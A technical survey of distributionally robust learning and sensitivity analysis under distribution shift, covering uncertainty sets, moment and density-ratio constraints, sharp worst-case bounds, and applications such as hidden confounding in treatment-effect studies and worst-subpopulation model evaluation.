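# Side information and smaller uncertainty sets in distributionally robust learning under distribution shift

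## Worst-case guarantees under distribution shift, and what a constraint adds

Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing a model, estimate or decision by its performance under the worst-case probability distribution in a given set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers have since applied the method to distribution shift, where the data come from one place or period and people use the model in another. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its own patients and a second hospital installs it, any guarantee about the model's error rate at the second hospital depends on an assumption about how its patients may differ from those of the first.

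The *source distribution* Q produced the available data, and the *target distribution* P is where the model will be used. The *density ratio* w = dP/dQ is how many times as likely a case is under the target as under the source. For any loss ℓ, E_P[ℓ] = E_Q[w·ℓ], so weighting by w turns averages over the source into averages over the target. This requires that every kind of case that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) adopt that condition in *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* and remark that nearly all neighbouring fields do the same.

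An analyst who knew w could reweight the source cases to match the target distribution. Since w is usually unknown, she instead works with an *uncertainty set*, the set of target distributions she considers possible. She then computes a *worst-case bound*, the largest (or smallest) value that the quantity of interest takes over the set. The bound holds for the real target if the set contains it. A bound is *sharp* if some distribution consistent with all the assumptions attains it, so only new information can tighten it.

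For the two hospitals, let x = 1 for patients over 65 and x = 0 for everyone else. Suppose the source patients are divided as follows.

| | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or younger (x = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Over 65 (x = 1) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The model errs on 20% of source patients, with error rates of 10% in the younger half and 30% in the older half. At the second hospital, only a fifth of the patients are over 65. Suppose the model has the same error rate within each age group there, although the analyst cannot observe this. Its overall error rate at the second hospital is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. The target is easier than the source, and a good guarantee should be near 0.14.

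### Balls around the source

The usual uncertainty set is a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the source. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The *chi-square divergence* is the source average of (w − 1)². The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chi-square ball contains only reweightings of cases already in the source, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with altered cases.

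The second hospital's density ratio relative to the source is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for younger patients and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for older ones. Its chi-square divergence from the source is therefore 0.36, so a chi-square ball must have at least that radius to contain it. The target's loss exceeds the source's by E_Q[(w − 1)(ℓ − E_Q[ℓ])]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most √(ρ Var_Q(ℓ)) for any target in a ball of radius ρ. Here the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the bound on the target's error rate is 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44. A reweighting that multiplies every error by 2.2 and every correct case by 0.7 attains it. Total variation gives a weaker guarantee, because the second hospital lies at distance 0.30 and a ball of that radius allows an error rate of 0.50.

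Even with the smallest ball that works, the analyst can guarantee only that the error rate is at most 44%, at a hospital where the model makes fewer errors than at home. The guarantee is this loose because a distance measures how much two distributions differ, but not how they differ. The real shift was entirely in the age mix, but the ball must also include every other shift of the same size, including one that goes entirely into raising the error rate. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent trains in one environment and acts in another. When the environments differ a lot, a set centred on the source must be large to include the target, and the policy that is best for the worst member of such a large set can do badly in the target environment.

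The analyst does not know the radius either. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues point out that without target data she cannot check it, and often cannot even make an informed choice. If the ball is meant to cover sampling noise, statistical rules can guide how the radius shrinks as data accumulate. If it is meant to cover shift, the choice depends partly on how much risk the decision maker will accept, and Blanchet and colleagues call it "not purely a statistical problem". Even a large ball may not contain the distributions that matter. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises several common divergence balls, including one based on a modified chi-square, for leaving out too many relevant distributions. If the centre is a finite sample and the true distribution is continuous, a ball built on likelihood ratios does not contain the true distribution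 at any radius.

### Side information, in two senses

An analyst who cannot name a radius often has *side information*, meaning knowledge about the target, beyond the source data, that rules out some candidate targets. Published statistics may supply a *feature moment*, the expected value of a chosen function of the data, such as the share of patients over 65. Knowledge of how the source data arose may justify a *density-ratio limit*, w ≤ B. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) proves that the distributions with density ratio at most 1/α are exactly those that could be a subpopulation making up a share α of the source. With B = 2, the second hospital's patients could have the same distribution as some half of the first hospital's patients, and the analyst need not know which half.

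Assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution in the population, such as symmetry, can also tighten worst-case bounds. In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) add such an assumption to limits on how likely each person was to enter a sample, which narrows the bounds on the population mean. They use this method to estimate the test scores of Aymara students, an ethnic minority in northern Chile.

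In operations research, "side information" has a different meaning. *Dynamic optimization with side information* (Bertsimas, McCord and Sturt, 2019) uses it for variables that the decision maker observes before acting, such as the brand, style and colour of a new garment, which help a fashion retailer predict demand before ordering stock. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (van Eekelen, 2024) uses it for an observed event on which one conditions. Such observations describe the case at hand, and the natural response is to look at similar past cases, whereas a census figure describes a whole population and restricts which populations are possible. The review by Blanchet and colleagues uses the term in both senses, so a literature search for it will return both bodies of work mixed together.

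Research on side information and research on distribution shift overlap in their use of density-ratio limits. Conditioning on an event of probability α can multiply the probability of any case by at most 1/α. In *Distributionally robust stochastic programs with side information based on trimmings*, Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2020) therefore look for the unknown conditional distribution among the "trimmings" of the joint distribution, which are the distributions that obey such a limit.

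### The bound for known averages and a ratio limit

Suppose the analyst knows the averages m of some functions g under the target P, so that E_P[g] = m, and assumes that the density ratio w of P to the source Q is at most B. The functions g always include the constant 1, whose average is 1, because the target's probabilities must sum to one. The candidate targets are those whose density ratios satisfy 0 ≤ w ≤ B and E_Q[w·g] = m. The worst-case expected loss is the largest value of E_Q[w·ℓ] among them.

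Searching through functions w directly is awkward, since there may be infinitely many cases to assign a weight to. The standard way round is duality, which replaces the search over distributions by a search over a few numbers. Pick any list of numbers λ, one for each function in g. Adding and subtracting λ·g inside the average changes nothing, and since the average of w·g is m,

E_P[ℓ] = E_Q[w·ℓ] = λ·m + E_Q[w·(ℓ − λ·g)].

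Now look at a single case. Where ℓ − λ·g is negative, the product w·(ℓ − λ·g) is at most zero. Where it is positive, the product is at most B·(ℓ − λ·g). Writing (a)+ for a when a is positive and for zero otherwise, the last term is never more than B·E_Q[(ℓ − λ·g)+]. This holds for every candidate target and every λ, so the analyst may choose the λ that makes the total smallest:

worst case of E_P[ℓ] = minimum over λ of { λ·m + B·E_Q[(ℓ − λ·g)+] }.

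The argument so far proves only that the left side is no greater than the right. Suppose w equals B wherever ℓ is above λ·g, 0 wherever ℓ is below it, and a value between 0 and B on ties. If its values on ties can be chosen so that w also reproduces the known averages, every inequality above becomes an equality and the bound is sharp. With finitely many cells, the problem is a linear programme, and equality holds whenever at least one candidate target exists. More general settings need a further condition. For known averages combined with a ball, *Decision-dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives one that amounts to requiring that the known values not lie on the boundary of the set of values the ball allows.

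The function λ·g combines features whose target averages are known, so its own target average, λ·m, is also known. Where the loss exceeds λ·g, the analyst must rely on the source data, and the bound adds B times the source average of the excess. Known features help to the extent that some combination of them accounts for the loss. If a combination reproduces the loss exactly, the excess is zero and λ·m is the true target loss. If the features have no bearing on the loss, only the constant is useful, and the bound reduces to the one given by the ratio limit alone, an average over the worst source losses. Without any ratio limit, B is infinite and λ·g cannot fall below the loss anywhere, even in rare cases.

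The formula's bound remains valid even when λ is chosen poorly, though it is looser. This matters because an analyst has to estimate λ from data and will get it slightly wrong. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) relies on this property in the case without outside averages, where the best λ is a quantile of the outcome and replacing the true quantile with any other function gives an equal or larger bound.

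The derivation also works when the lower limit on w is A instead of zero. The same case-by-case comparison then gives w·a ≤ A·a + (B − A)·(a)+ for any number a, and the remaining steps do not change. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) proves its bounds this way for weights with both lower and upper limits. A divergence ball can also replace the ratio limit. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) combines such balls with moment restrictions and again obtains a convex problem in a few variables.

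The mathematical problem behind these uses is a classical one. It is to find the extreme values of an integral over functions that lie between 0 and 1 and have prescribed moments. *Extremal solutions of the two-dimensional $L$-problem of moments, II* sets out the problem in its modern form. According to *Superresolution of principal semi-algebraic sets* (2020), Akhiezer and Krein developed the duality argument for it in about a dozen articles between 1934 and 1940, and named the problem after Markov.

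### The two hospitals again

In the diagnostic model, ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If we know only the ratio limit B = 2, the target may double the weight of both error cells, which raises the error rate from 0.20 to 0.40. The formula gives the same bound, 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, because the best λ is 0 when only the constant is available.

Without the limit, if the analyst knows only that 20% of the target's patients are over 65, the worst-case error rate is 1, because the model could fail on every patient in a target with that age mix. In terms of the cover, λ·g must reach 1 for both younger and older patients with an error, and the smallest λ·g that does so is the constant 1, which gives a bound of 1. Kuhn and colleagues note more generally that "strikingly different distributions can share identical moments", so that sets defined by moments alone always contain implausible members.

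When both constraints apply, the ratio limit keeps younger patients with errors to at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 of the target. It would let older patients with errors reach 0.30, but older patients make up only 0.20 of the target, so the error rate cannot exceed 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The formula gives the same bound with λ = 0 for the constant and λ = 1 for x. The cover then includes all the older patients, which adds 1 × 0.2, and the younger patients' uncovered errors add 2 × 0.05.

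| Assumptions about the target | Worst-case error rate | A target that attains it: younger correct, younger wrong, older correct, older wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.315, 0.11, 0.245, 0.33 |
| Share over 65 is 0.2 | 1.00 | 0, 0.80, 0, 0.20 |
| Ratio limit B = 2 | 0.40 | 0.3375, 0.10, 0.2625, 0.30 |
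| Share over 65 is 0.2, and B = 2 | 0.30 | 0.70, 0.10, 0, 0.20 |
| Share over 65 is 0.2, and covariate shift | 0.14 | 0.72, 0.08, 0.14, 0.06 |

The age share does not lower the bound by itself, but adding it to the ratio limit lowers the bound by a quarter. Two weak constraints can together give a tighter bound than either gives alone, because each excludes target distributions that the other allows. The age share fixes the age mix, which the ratio limit leaves free, but only the ratio limit restricts how often the model fails within an age group, and only slightly. Testing each piece of side information separately and discarding any that doesn't lower the bound is therefore a bad way to decide what to collect.

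The last row adds *covariate shift*, the assumption that the inputs change in frequency while the outcome given the inputs keeps its distribution. Here that means the model errs on 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at both hospitals. The density ratio can then depend only on age, and the known share fixes it at 1.6 for younger patients and 0.4 for older ones. Only one target distribution remains, and its error rate is 0.14. The ratio limit of 2 is now redundant because neither ratio exceeds it. Most of the gain comes from the strong assumption that the model's error rates by age are the same at the second hospital, which cannot be checked from the first hospital's records.

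Each number λ is a *dual multiplier*, the rate at which the worst-case bound moves when the known value in a constraint changes. The multiplier on the age share is 1, so if 25% of the target's patients were over 65 instead of 20%, the bound would rise from 0.30 to 0.35. The bound keeps rising at this rate until the share reaches 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.90 the multiplier is zero and the bound stays at 0.40, the same as without the constraint. A known average improves the guarantee when its value forces the target away from the cases where the loss is high, and an average that hasn't changed between hospitals may not do that. For example, learning that the second hospital has the same half-and-half age mix as the first would not improve the guarantee.

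Cortes-Gomez and colleagues ran the comparison on simulated data and on US census survey data. They drew biased samples from a population whose true values they knew, then used each sample to bound an average or a regression coefficient. One competitor was a chi-square ball with its radius set to the true divergence, which no analyst would know in practice. In most settings, the known averages still gave the tighter interval.

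More averages shrink the uncertainty set further. Mehrotra and Papp (2018), in *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming*, consider a sequence of sets, each fixing more of the target's moments than the one before. They prove that if the data lie in a bounded region and the loss is continuous, the optimal worst-case loss converges to the best loss attainable under the true distribution. With four cells, three suitable averages besides the constant determine all four masses. With many continuous variables, getting close to that limit may take many more averages. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at an error is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it. In practice, the analyst has a few averages and an interval.

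### What more source data can settle

With both the age share and the ratio limit in force, the error rate at the second hospital lies between 0 and 0.30. Both ends are attainable, and the lower one occurs when the target contains only patients whom the model gets right. The calculation treated the four source masses as exact, so the width of the interval does not depend on the sample size. This is a case of *partial identification*, where even unlimited source data would fix the target quantity only to an interval. Only further knowledge about the second hospital can narrow it.

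The analyst also faces sampling error, because she estimates the four masses from a finite number of patients. The upper bound here is 0.20 plus twice the mass of the cell with source mass 0.05. The standard error of the estimated bound is about 0.014 with 1,000 source patients and about 0.0014 with 100,000. More data therefore let her locate the ends of the interval more precisely, but don't bring them closer together.

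A complete statement of uncertainty has to include both. This is harder when the analyst must also use the sample to judge which weights satisfy the constraints, because the set itself is then an estimate. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*, deal with this by relaxing the estimated set. In an earlier draft, *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) loosen the constraints until the set contains the true set with probability at least 1 − α₁, then compute a confidence interval at level 1 − α₂ over the looser set. The resulting interval has coverage of at least 1 − α₁ − α₂ in large samples.

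Their application shows that the two kinds of uncertainty can behave very differently. UK Biobank is a health study of more than 500,000 volunteers, with a response rate of 5.5%, and its participants differ from the British population in education and health. Tudball and colleagues estimated how much an extra year of school, brought about by a 1972 reform in England, raised the probability of earning more than £31,000 a year. When they only limited the selection probabilities to between 0.01 and 1, the effect lay between −1.509 and 2.694. That interval excludes nothing, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. They then added all their other constraints: a parametric form for the selection probabilities, the direction in which sex, education, income and exercise affect enrolment, the response rate, and the share of men in the population. The interval shrank to between 0.176 and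 0.27, but the 95% confidence interval around it ran from 0.003 to 0.456, nearly five times as wide. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore came from sampling and could be reduced by adding participants, whereas without the constraints even a far larger cohort would have left the effect unknown.

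## Limits on the density ratio: hidden selection into treatment

Sometimes the only assumption an analyst is willing to make about a shift is a limit on the density ratio, w ≤ B. The worst target distribution then gives weight B to the source cases with the highest losses and weight zero to the rest. Because its probabilities must sum to one, the cases with weight B make up a share 1/B of the source. The worst-case mean is therefore the average loss over the worst 1/B of source cases, which researchers in finance call the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

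The general formula from the previous section agrees. With only the constant as a known feature, it becomes

worst case of E_P[ℓ] = minimum over η of { η + B·E_Q[(ℓ − η)+] },

and the best η is the loss at the edge of the worst 1/B share. For the diagnostic model with B = 2, the worst half of the patients includes all of the errors, which gives the same 0.40 as before.

Often the analyst also assumes that no kind of case becomes much rarer, and sets 1/Λ ≤ w ≤ Λ for some Λ above 1. This two-sided problem reduces to the one-sided one. Write

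w = 1/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ)·v.

Every candidate target is then a mixture. A share 1/Λ of it has the source distribution, and the rest has density ratio v relative to the source. Since w averages 1 over the source, v does too. The lower limit on w means that v is at least 0, and the upper limit means that v is at most (Λ − 1/Λ)/(1 − 1/Λ) = Λ + 1. The adversary therefore controls only the second part of the mixture, with a one-sided limit of Λ + 1:

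worst-case mean = (1/Λ) × mean + (1 − 1/Λ) × average of the worst 1/(Λ + 1) share.

The best case has the same form, with the best share in place of the worst. For the diagnostic model with Λ = 2, the worst third of patients has an error rate of 0.20/0.333 = 0.60 and the best third has no errors. The error rate at the second hospital lies between 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. The one-sided limit gave a range of 0 to 0.40, so the extra assumption raises only the lower end.

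### Treated people as the source, untreated people as the target

Statisticians have studied the two-sided limit most closely when estimating a treatment's effect without an experiment, which is a less obvious case of distribution shift. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, recall how badly this can go wrong. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who received beta carotene. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off already, and the observational studies probably had not fully adjusted for these differences.

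Each person has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, but the data contain only one of the two. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). The data also contain some characteristics x of each person, and the *propensity score* e(x) is the share of people with characteristics x who received the treatment. If nothing else that matters for the outcome influenced who received the treatment, the treated people with characteristics x are a representative sample of everyone with those characteristics. An unmeasured factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, called a *confounder*, biases this sample.

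The source distribution is then that of Y(1) among treated people with characteristics x, and the target distribution is that of Y(1) among untreated people with the same characteristics. Nobody ever observes the target. Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006 to limit the shift between the two through the odds of treatment. In his *marginal sensitivity model*, learning a person's hidden factors u could change her odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. If e₀(x, u) is the probability of treatment given both x and u, then

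1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x, u)/(1 − e₀(x, u))] ÷ [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

With Λ = 1 there is no hidden selection. With Λ = 2, someone whose recorded characteristics give her an even chance of treatment has a true chance between one third and two thirds. The model doesn't limit the number of hidden factors or how strongly they affect the outcome. The hidden factor may even be the outcome Y(1), as if doctors could foresee how each patient would respond.

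That extreme case gives limits on the density ratio. By Bayes' rule, the density of Y(1) at y among untreated people with characteristics x, divided by its density among treated people with the same x, equals the odds of treatment given x alone divided by the odds given both x and y. Tan's condition puts this ratio between 1/Λ and Λ. The mean of Y(1) among untreated people with characteristics x is therefore at most the mixture derived above, applied to treated people with the same x. Tan posed the problem of maximising this mean but did not solve it. Jacob Dorn, Kevin Guo and Nathan Kallus solved it in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*.

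Hidden selection within such a bound can account for all of an apparent effect. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug, and no patient characteristics are recorded. Of those who take it, 30% have a complication, against 20% of the others, so the drug seems to add 10 percentage points. Each group's complication rate under the other treatment is unobserved. For a yes-or-no outcome this rare, the two-sided limit lets it differ from the observed rate under that treatment by a factor of up to Λ in either direction. With Λ = 1.5, the patients who did not take the drug might have had a rate of only 20% on it, and those who took it might have had a rate of 30% without it. The overall rate would then be 25% with or without the drug, so the drug would have no average effect. With Λ = 2, the average effect could be anywhere from −7.5 to +30 percentage points.

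This calculation subtracts the highest possible mean of Y(0) from the lowest possible mean of Y(1), which gives a sharp bound only if one hidden factor can produce both means at once. Dorn and Guo (2021) proved in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that this is possible in Tan's model, so the interval for the effect is sharp. In Paul Rosenbaum's older model, the same subtraction does not always give a sharp interval.

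### Bounds from reweighting

A common way to estimate a treatment effect is to give each treated person the weight 1/e(x). She then stands for herself and for (1 − e(x))/e(x) untreated people with her characteristics. For example, a treated person with propensity 1/4 has weight 4 and stands for herself and three others. Hidden selection multiplies the number of others by the factor w. With Λ = 2, that number could be between 1.5 and 6, so her weight could be between 2.5 and 7 instead of 4.

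Zhao and colleagues let every weight vary within its limits and find the largest and smallest possible weighted averages. There are as many unknown weights as people, but the computation is easy because in the extreme solution, everyone whose outcome is above some cutoff has the largest allowed weight and everyone below it has the smallest, or the reverse. A computer only has to sort the people by outcome and try each cutoff. Tan had noticed that linear programming gives these extremes, but he did not account for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it by drawing many resamples of the data and recomputing both extremes in each. The confidence interval runs from a low quantile of the minima to a high quantile of the maxima.

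They applied the method to 1,107 American adults, of whom 234 had eaten more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in the past month and 873 had eaten one or none. The outcome was the base-2 logarithm of blood mercury concentration, so an effect of 1 means the concentration doubles.

| Λ | Range of estimated effects | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.63 to 2.06 |
| 1.65 | 1.33 to 2.37 | 1.11 to 2.55 |
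| 2.72 | 0.83 to 2.84 | 0.61 to 2.99 |
| 7.39 | −0.10 to 3.78 | −0.30 to 4.01 |
| 20.09 | −0.91 to 4.78 | −1.15 to 4.99 |

If there was no hidden selection, eating a lot of fish multiplied blood mercury by about 3.6. Even if hidden factors could change the odds of being a heavy fish eater by a factor of 2.72, the effect would still be clearly positive. But the confidence intervals may be unreliable, because some estimated propensities are as low as 0.014, which makes the weights very large. In the paper's simulations with 200 people and some propensities near zero, intervals with a nominal error rate of 10% failed up to 34% of the time.

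Readers of similar tables elsewhere should check which model the parameter belongs to. Rosenbaum's 1987 model compares the odds of treatment of two people with the same recorded characteristics, while Tan's compares one person's odds with those of everyone who shares her recorded characteristics. If two people's odds differ from the average by a factor of √Λ in opposite directions, they differ from each other by a factor of Λ, so the same number is a stronger assumption in Rosenbaum's model. In the fish data, a matched-pairs analysis with Rosenbaum's parameter at 7.39 still finds a positive effect, with a 90% interval from 0.58 to 3.65. That analysis also assumes that fish raises everyone's log mercury by the same amount.

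### The condition that the weights must meet

Dorn and Guo showed that the bounds of Zhao and colleagues are almost always wider than Tan's assumption requires. The analyst knows the recorded characteristics of the untreated people as well as those of the treated. She therefore knows the target average of every function of x, and the correct weights must reproduce all of these averages. If Z is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, then for any function h,

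E[h(X)·Z/e₀(X, U)] = E[h(X)].

The bounds of Zhao and colleagues do not use this side information. Dorn and Guo illustrate the problem with an example in which a coin toss decides who receives treatment. The single characteristic x is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and the outcome is normal with mean x and variance 1. Consider weights that correspond to a treatment probability of 1/3 for everyone with negative x and 2/3 for everyone else. These weights satisfy the limit Λ = 2, but they cannot be right, because half of each group in the data received treatment. A search that allows such weights can move the average outcome just by changing the share of people with a high x, even though the distribution of x is known.

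The sharp bound for this example follows from the two-sided formula. The top third of a standard normal distribution averages 1.09, so among untreated people with characteristic x, the mean of Y(1) is at most 0.5 × 1.09 = 0.545 above x. Half of the people are untreated and x averages zero, so the overall mean of Y(1) lies between −0.27 and 0.27. In large samples, the interval of Zhao and colleagues is at least ±0.27·√(σ² + 1), because it depends on the outcome's whole spread, including the part that x explains. It is at least twice as wide as the sharp interval when σ² = 3, and at least ten times as wide when σ² = 99.

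Dorn and Guo proved that a single condition is enough to repair this for each bound. It comes from an infinite set, with one condition for each function h. Tan had seen these conditions in 2006 and thought it intractable to impose them all. For the upper bound, let q(x) be the outcome level that a share 1/(Λ + 1) of the treated people with characteristics x exceed. This is a conditional quantile of the outcome, and for Λ = 2 it marks off the top third at each x. The upper bound is sharp if the weights reproduce the known average of q(X). The lower bound needs the corresponding quantile at the lower end of the outcome distribution.

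To see why, let w = Λ for treated people whose outcome is above q(x) and w = 1/Λ for those below. At every x, a share 1/(Λ + 1) of people have the first value and a share Λ/(Λ + 1) have the second, so w averages Λ/(Λ + 1) + 1/(Λ + 1) = 1. These weights therefore leave the distribution of x unchanged and meet all of the conditions. Any other weights that obey the ratio limits and reproduce only the average of q(X) can change the mean outcome only through the weighted average of the remainder, Y − q(x). That average is largest when w is as large as allowed wherever the remainder is positive and as small as allowed wherever it is negative, as in the first set of weights. The other weights therefore cannot give a higher mean, and adding the conditions that the analyst leaves out would exclude many more sets of weights without changing the bound.

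In the terms of the previous section, q(x) is the combination λ·g of known features that gives the tightest bound on the outcome. Balancing gains nothing if q is the same at every x, because its average is then known without looking at the characteristics. In the diagnostic example, fewer than a third of patients in either age group have an error, so q is 0 for both groups and balancing doesn't help.

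When the outcome is normal at each x, Dorn and Guo give an explicit formula for the width of the sharp interval. For Λ = 2, the interval extends on either side of the estimated effect by about 0.55 times the outcome's standard deviation among people with the same x, averaged over x. An effect is therefore harder to attribute entirely to hidden selection if it is large or if the recorded characteristics predict the outcome well. If the characteristics and the treatment determined the outcome exactly, hidden selection could not bias the estimate, however large Λ was.

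### Intervals from an estimated quantile

The analyst has to estimate q(x) by regression, and a poor estimate makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. The correct weights reproduce the average of every function of x, including a bad estimate of q, so requiring the weights to reproduce that estimate's average cannot exclude the correct ones. A bad estimate only leaves in some impossible weights, so the interval lies between the sharp interval and the one without balancing.

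This protection holds for large samples and depends on a good estimate of the propensity score. Dorn and Guo's confidence intervals also require a correct parametric model of that score. Their simulations with 500 people and Λ = 2 included two settings. In one, the outcome rose linearly with five characteristics, and in the other it jumped at certain values of two of them. The 90% confidence intervals covered the whole range of possible effects at the following rates.

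| Method | Linear outcome | Outcome with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | at least 99% |
| Balancing a quantile from linear regression | 85.4% | at least 99% |
| Balancing a quantile from a random forest | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Balancing the characteristics directly | 81.3% | at least 99% |

Coverage of 100% for a nominal 90% interval suggests that the interval is wider than necessary. In the linear setting, however, the linear method's intervals covered too rarely, even though its model was correct. Dorn and Guo trace part of the shortfall to a small bias in the estimated bounds. The guarantee against intervals that are too narrow is therefore not fully reliable with a sample of a few hundred people.

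Dorn and Guo use real data to estimate the effect of union membership on wages among 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. The weighted comparison gives a difference of 0.23 in log wages, or about 26%, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.27. Economists have long suspected that part of this difference comes from skill, because skilled workers may be more likely to get union jobs and would earn more anyway. If skill could double or halve the odds of membership, the confidence interval includes zero without balancing but excludes it with balancing. The two ranges of point estimates are close, though, and both exclude zero, the unbalanced one only just. Balancing made a small difference here, which happened to be enough to move the confidence interval across the conventional threshold for significance. Dorn and Guo expect larger gains where the recorded characteristics predict the outcome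 better.

Their theory covers only continuous outcomes. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* extends it to yes-or-no outcomes and reduces the dependence on the propensity score. Its estimator combines the propensity score with a regression model of the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds are valid in large samples if either of the two is accurate, and sharp if the outcome model is. The paper applies the estimator to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within a day of admission. If there is no hidden selection, the procedure lowers 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points. The older bounds reach zero at Λ = 1.17 and the sharp ones at Λ = 1.23. After allowing for sampling error, the evidence of harm disappears at Λ = 1.12. The finding is fragile even with the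 sharp bounds, since doctors who saw signs of illness that the records lack could easily have changed the odds of treatment by more than 12%.

### The worst subpopulation

The same limit is also useful for evaluating prediction models. A developer may want to know how a model performs on groups that nobody has thought to define, such as older women of one ethnicity with a particular illness. Every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source has a density ratio of at most 1/α, so the CVaR of the loss bounds the average loss in each of them.

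That bound is often needlessly high because it allows for "subpopulations" that consist of the cases the model happened to get wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, John Duchi, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Hongseok Namkoong instead let the density ratio depend only on the inputs. A target distribution that gives more weight to some input x must then increase the weight of all cases with that input by the same factor, whether the model got them right or wrong. The bound is therefore computed by averaging the loss at each x and taking the CVaR of these averages. In the diagnostic example with age as the only input, the worst half of the source is the older half, so the bound on the error rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

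The paper illustrates the difference with a regression problem in which 15% of cases have no noise and the other 85% are very noisy. A straight line through the origin that minimises the average loss fits the majority and is far off for the minority. If the adversary may pick any cases, it mostly picks majority cases with large random errors, and the resulting bound is much too high. If it may choose cases only by their inputs, it selects the minority.

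These input-only targets change only the distribution of x, whereas in the treatment problem that distribution was known and hidden selection changed the outcome given x. This assumption, called covariate shift, is reasonable when human annotators produce the label by looking at the input. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong warn that it may fail when predicting whether an offender will reoffend, because unrecorded income or location can differ between groups.

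The tighter bound is harder to estimate because the data contain individual losses, not the average loss at each input. If several annotators can label the same input, the analyst can average their labels, and the error of the estimated bound shrinks at the usual square-root rate in the number of inputs or of labels per input, whichever is smaller. If each input is a unique person, the analyst has only one loss per input and must borrow information from similar people. In the guarantee for models trained this way, the error shrinks very slowly with the sample size n, at best like n^(−1/(d+1)) for d input variables. With nine variables, halving that error would take about a thousand times as much data. The method did better in its authors' experiments, and they suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic.

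Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid part of the difficulty by evaluating a finished model instead of training a robust one. They choose some attributes, such as age and race, and fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from them. On data held out from this fit, they average the highest predicted losses and correct for errors in the predictions. The corrected estimate can converge at the usual square-root rate even if the second model converges more slowly. Given a maximum acceptable loss, they also compute the smallest share α at which the worst subpopulation's average loss stays within that limit, and use this share as a certificate of robustness.

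One of their applications is dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Across 4,788 patients, simple linear regression did about as well as three other methods, even for the worst 5%. But all four methods did badly on that 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

A second application tested the evaluation against later data. It compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images, all with an accuracy of about 60% on images from the same years as the training data. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation had the lowest average loss on those images, at 2.44. A network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had an average loss of 2.78 but the lowest worst-subpopulation loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network's loss was 2.84 and the other network's was 2.94.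 On images from Africa, where all four networks did worst, the CLIP network's loss was 3.08 and the other's was 4.46. The evaluation therefore picked the network that had the lower loss on later images, without using any later data. Its bound did not strictly apply to those images, because no reweighting of images taken up to 2013 produces images from 2016. The ranking of the four networks still carried over, which is encouraging but does not guarantee the same result beyond this one dataset.

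### Extensions since 2025

Tan's original model assumes a single treatment that people either receive or do not. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) extends the model to treatments that vary in dose, and its condition reduces to Tan's when there are only two doses. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses a version that Tan published in 2025 for treatments at two successive times, with a separate limit for each. The distribution of a person's outcome under a given sequence of treatments may differ depending on whether she followed the sequence at the first time and at the second. Each limit bounds the density ratio for one of these times. The paper applies this version to a study of how becoming a victim of crime affects later offending.

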